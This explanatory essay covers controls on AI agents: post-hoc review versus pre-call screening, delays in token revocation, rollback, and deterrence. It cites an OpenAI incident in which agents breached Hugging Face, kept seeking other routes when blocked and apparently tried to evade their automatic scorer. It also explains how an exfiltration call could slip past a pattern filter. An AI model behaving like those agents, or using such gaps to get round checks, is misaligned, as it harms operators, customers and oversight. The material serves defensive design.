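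OpenAI ran these preliminary experiments, which favour its own product, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. OpenAI doesn't report how often auto-review would have blocked harmless calls, so nobody can tell whether a team would have left it switched on. Replaying old transcripts also can't show what the agents would have done after a block. By OpenAI's own account, these agents rarely gave up, so they might well have looked for another way.

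OpenAI says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if it had received a better response than the 27 June alert did.

When the responsible teams receive a severe alert from this monitoring, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, staff would have had to pause the run, because they had already established that the alert was genuine.

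## When review after the fact can make up for missing screening

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to shorten the time between an alert and a pause. How much this helps depends on whether the agent keeps causing harm before the pause and how much of the harm someone can repair afterwards.

### A simple model of the loss

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay customers whom the firm never charged twice. The fault repeats at a steady rate until someone stops it, and the firm gets some of the money back. The expected lasting loss is

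lasting loss = rate × delay × cost per harm × irreversible share × share that screening misses

The delay runs until the harm stops, so it includes the time the firm needs to detect the problem and react. In an invented example, an agent issues two wrong refunds an hour at $500 each, and the firm can't recover 30% of the money. Without screening, the last factor is 1.

- Stopped after 1 hour: 2 × 1 × $500 × 0.30 × 1 = $300
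- Stopped after 72 hours: 2 × 72 × $500 × 0.30 × 1 = $21,600
- Stopped after 72 hours, with a screen that stops 80% of the wrong refunds: $21,600 × 0.20 = $4,320

Without a screen, the firm could limit the loss to the same $4,320 by stopping the fault within 14.4 hours, and stopping it within one hour would make the loss far smaller. For a fault like this, prompt review can replace a fairly good screen. But with a delay of nine days, the longest in the OpenAI case, the loss would be $64,800.

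An operator who uses this formula should enter the average delay, not the typical one. If the firm stops nine faults out of ten after an hour and the tenth, which runs over a long weekend, after 72 hours, the typical loss is $300 but the average is $2,430, because the tenth fault costs more than the other nine combined.

A screen that stops 80% of wrong refunds might stop four out of five whatever the fault, or it might stop four kinds of fault completely and miss a fifth every time. The expected loss is $4,320 either way, but in the second case, one fault in five costs the full $21,600. Screens that match fixed patterns are probably closer to the second case, since a repeating fault tends to produce similar calls.

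The model also leaves out the staff time that repairs take and treats the irreversible share as fixed. That share probably grows with the delay, as customers spend the money or close their accounts.

The calculation changes for a harm that happens once and can't be undone. Say the agent posts the payment system's password on a public web page, and the firm puts the cost at $50,000. Rate and delay no longer matter, so the expected loss is the cost times the share that screening misses. Without a screen, the expected loss is $50,000 whether the firm notices after a minute or after three days, and the 80% screen reduces it to $10,000.

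Noticing the password leak early still helps, because the firm can change the password and prevent further thefts, but it can't undo what a thief did in the first minute. The leak of the customer list at call 35 is worse, because the firm can't change its customers' names or complaints as it can a password.

### From an alert to a limit on harm

A finding in a log reduces the loss only if somebody acts on it. For the refund agent, the firm needs to arrange five things in advance:

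1. The alert goes to a named person who has the authority to stop the agent, and to a deputy when that person is away.
2. That person stops the run and any work it has passed on.
3. The firm revokes the agent's tokens, along with any that it obtained for sub-agents.
4. Staff undo what they can.
5. The firm tells the people affected what happened and what they can do about it.

At OpenAI on 27 June, the process produced an alert, but the staff who received it advised against stopping. A firm can automate part of this decision. Aegis, a firewall for tool calls built by Yuan and colleagues, includes automatic revocation after repeated violations. Wrongly pausing a refund agent delays refunds by an hour or two, so an automatic pause makes sense there. It would be riskier for an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running.

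Stopping the run may not stop actions the agent has already requested. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the first token and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still carry out the action, because a queue had already accepted a message from the agent. In the refund task, the eleven replies might already be in the mail server's queue when the supervisor kills the harness, and the server would still send them.

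Zhu and Wang's remedy is a barrier at each system that can still carry out the work, such as the mail server or the payment system. In a small test suite, the late action went through in runs with only a cancellation and in a run that withdrew the authority without barriers. In the runs with barriers, the barriers rejected it. Zhu and Wang also warn against shutting down everything the agent started, because a shared sub-agent may be doing legitimate work for someone else.

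### How long a revoked token keeps working

If a thief has copied the refund agent's token, stopping the agent doesn't help, and the firm has to invalidate the token. *RFC 7009* (Lodderstedt, 2013), the OAuth standard for this, lets a program ask the authorization server to invalidate a token and, where applicable, others from the same grant. But many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves without contacting that server, so they don't detect that the token has been revoked.

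*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security consultancy ERNW, examines this gap in Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft has tried to close it by signaling its services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. The table shows ERNW's figures alongside two simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | How long a revoked token can keep working |
|---|---|
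| The service looks up every token with the authorization server | Until the next request |
| Ten-minute token, no lookup | Up to 10 minutes |
| Microsoft token, no revocation signal | Up to 90 minutes |
| Microsoft token, with a signal | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, up to 5 minutes at Exchange |
| Long-lived Microsoft token, if no event triggers a signal | Up to 28 hours |

ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, and Microsoft allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Coverage is a bigger problem, since only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported the signal. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. Narrowing an agent's permissions can also take longer than revoking them, since Microsoft says a change in group membership may take a day to take effect.

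In the refund example, an extra 90 minutes adds three wrong refunds and $450 in lasting losses, which is more than the fault cost in its first hour.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a new token format. It favors online lookups and mentions five-minute tokens as the alternative. According to ERNW, Microsoft considers a lookup for every request too resource-intensive. Both positions are reasonable, because Microsoft handles an enormous number of requests, while a mail-order firm's agent makes a few dozen calls per task and the delay would hardly matter.

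A revocation signal can be delivered and still have no effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent a revocation to two programs, each of which was supposed to pass it to four gateways. Both programs confirmed receipt and stored the message, but the researchers had cut one off from its gateways. Those gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The researchers split the calls about evenly between the two groups of gateways, so the share let through doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

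A further test used a live agent on ten tasks. The gateways denied all 31 later calls when the revocation reached them, but allowed 344 calls when it didn't, and 145 changes to files or databases followed. After revoking a token, the firm should therefore test that each service refuses it.

A cap on the number of actions limits the damage even if revocation fails. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that work only for a fixed number of operations. If the refund agent's credential covers 20 refunds of up to $500 each, the lasting loss can't exceed 20 × $500 × 0.30 = $3,000 per credential, even if nobody looks at the log for a week.

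### Undoing the damage

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: the earlier state was saved in full, whoever restores it already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log that includes the old value of an order record can meet the first condition, but it doesn't help with the other two.

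Restoring the earlier state can also destroy good work. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer then edited it, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A more careful method compared the versions to remove only the agent's edit. It worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

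A firm might instead restore the agent to an earlier point, but this is risky because it doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. If the firm returns the refund agent to its state before call 19, the agent may issue the eleven refunds again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and consults the record when someone restores an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at an operation need an identifier that stays the same. The payment system could use such an identifier to recognise a second attempt at the same refund.

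Few agent systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before every destructive action, but its rollback covers only systems under the operator's control. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect other systems.

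Telling an agent about its mistake and letting it clean up is risky because the reviewer could be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work after a false accusation. One remedy held back destructive calls until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. In tests with two models, this reduced wrongful corrections by about 72%. The agents still made false confessions, though less often, so a reviewer shouldn't take an agent's apology as proof that it did something wrong.

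### The case for checking every call

Yuan and colleagues take the strict position that logging an action after the attempt is not the same as controlling it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies checks on agents' commands and file edits, adds that a person can't audit every action of a fast agent. It also argues that allowing a harmful action is worse than wrongly refusing a safe one, because an operator can recover from the refusal but not always from the harm.

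Aegis shows what such a check might look like. It extracts all text from a tool call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack. It then applies the operator's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent waits for up to five minutes while a call is on hold.

The check's median delay of 8.3 milliseconds would add about a third of a second to the refund task, so speed is a weak reason to leave out a check of this kind. At its false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the check would wrongly flag about one call in every two tasks.

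The attack test is much less informative. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but its designers had chosen them, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the filter. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, Aegis could still miss about 6% of real attacks. Only two of the 48 were attempts to send data out, which is the harm in the refund task.

Call 35 would probably have been hard for Aegis to screen. Aegis's data-leak pattern matches calls that contain more than 5 kilobytes of text and an outside web address. If the harness passes an attachment by its file name, the arguments contain only a recipient, a short message and "customers.csv". Aegis also checks for personal data, including e-mail addresses, but if an e-mail address alone were enough to hold a call, it would hold all eleven replies.

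Jing tested a different design on 313 cases, including 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation. Without protection, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time. Judging the calls reduced this to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox to complete the system reduced it to 7.7%. The 7.7% figure relies partly on a simulation of the sandbox. Actually running 66 of the cases gave a similar total, but the results for individual cases often differed from the simulation.

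The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. If that rate applied to each call, it would refuse four or five of the refund task's 40 calls. An operator who has to recover from several wrong refusals per task will probably switch the check off.

### What such checks miss

The opposing argument starts from harms that result from a series of permitted steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that asks two others to make a purchase and allows each to buy one item. Both stay within their limit, but together they buy two. Even Surapani and colleagues, who want a decision on every call, leave this problem open.

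A check can prevent some of these harms if it keeps a running total. Before each purchase, a shared system can reserve one item from the total allowed. It has to check the remainder and reserve the item in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last one. This works for quantities and amounts of money. It's much harder to write a rule against an agent that reveals a little about a few customers every day, because each e-mail looks harmless. A reviewer who reads a month of log entries together has a better chance of noticing the pattern.

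Nian and colleagues argue that operators need records in any case, because blocking a call doesn't establish who was responsible or whether the system followed its rules. They divide the methods into inspecting a system before deployment, enforcing rules during a run and recovering evidence afterwards, and conclude that none is enough on its own.

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes logging. Two of Aegis's three designers also helped write *Auditable Agents*, and Aegis keeps a signed log of its own decisions. The two camps disagree about which actions may run without a check, and the answer depends on the action. Yuan and colleagues are right about the leaked password, but "no control" is an exaggeration for the wrong refunds, where a one-hour review works much better than the 80% screen.

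### Sorting actions by what can go wrong

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a default for each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1 | The operator can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
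| R4 | Irreversible, including any disclosure | Never act without approval |

The classes depend on assumptions that people don't always share. When one author reviewed 148 tools with an AI model's help, his ratings matched the team's draft list for only 75. Where they differed, his rating was usually stricter.

Reversibility also isn't the same as severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. A clumsy reply to a customer can't be undone, but nobody would hire a person to approve every reply. The firm should therefore also consider reach, meaning how many people or systems a single mistake can affect. Reversibility and reach together give a workable way to divide up the refund agent's actions.

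| Treatment | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | Sending a file outside the firm; deleting data that has no backup; changing who has access; paying into a new bank account | One mistake can do lasting damage or open the way to more |
| Log, and review within hours | Refunds up to $500 to the original card; replies without attachments; changes to an order whose old value the firm has saved | Each mistake is small or mostly repairable, but mistakes add up |
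| Log, and read a sample | Looking up a single order; writing a draft; searching the product catalogue | A mistake changes nothing and reaches nobody outside |

The firm can use the loss model to set review times. If it is willing to lose $1,000 per fault, someone has to stop the refund fault within about 3.3 hours ($1,000 ÷ $300 per hour) of the first wrong refund.

It is hard to say whether later review is enough for the export of the customer table at call 18. The firm can delete the exported file, but this only helps if the file hasn't been sent out. The agent sent it 17 calls later, probably within minutes, which was too soon for any reviewer to react. The firm should either check large exports before they run or make sure that it checks every outgoing file before it is sent.

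Checks that depend on the order of events can help here. Waghmare and Sufi tested one such rule on recordings of earlier runs, which included 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action. Once an agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Attacks caught, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs |
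|---|---|---|
| Ask only for severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also take into account what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The rule catches eleven more attacks with only nine more pauses, but all eleven depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out. If the rule treats web visits as ordinary reading, it catches 18 attacks, as before. We also can't tell from the recordings what a person would have answered at each pause.

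In the refund task, this rule would require the employee to approve all eleven replies, because the agent has read customer data by then. A rule about attachments to outside addresses would require only one approval, at call 35, so the employee would be less likely to approve without reading.

### Whether the prospect of review deters anyone

An employee who knows that a supervisor reads the payment log may decide not to refund a friend who never bought anything. Review then prevents the harm without any screening. But this works only if she believes someone would notice and she has something to lose, such as her job. If the firm reviews 2% of its sessions and she plans a single false refund, she may decide the risk is worth taking.

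There's little evidence on how far this extends to agents. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their evidence covers security flaws in existing projects, the delay a check adds and the recovery of missing records. It doesn't cover whether anyone behaves better when they expect an audit.

The reasoning that works for the employee mostly fails for the agent. The refund agent has no wages or reputation to lose, and nothing the firm does next week can affect the run that is choosing an action now. A developer can write in the agent's instructions that staff review every action, but that is only more text for the model to weigh against the fraudster's hidden line. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action and then had them judge proposed actions. The models let 78.1% of the dangerous ones through. Jing tested an order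 rather than a warning about review, so a warning might work differently, but it would be unwise to rely on one.

A model that does react to the prospect of review may try to get around it, just as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently meant to get around their automatic scorer.

Developers can use what reviewers find to change an agent's training or instructions, which may make later runs safer, but this corrects the agent after a failure rather than deterring it. Review can still deter the people around the agent. A manager may hesitate to leave the export tool switched on if the log will show who approved it. An employee who issues a false refund herself can't easily blame the agent if the agent has its own identity in the payment system's log.
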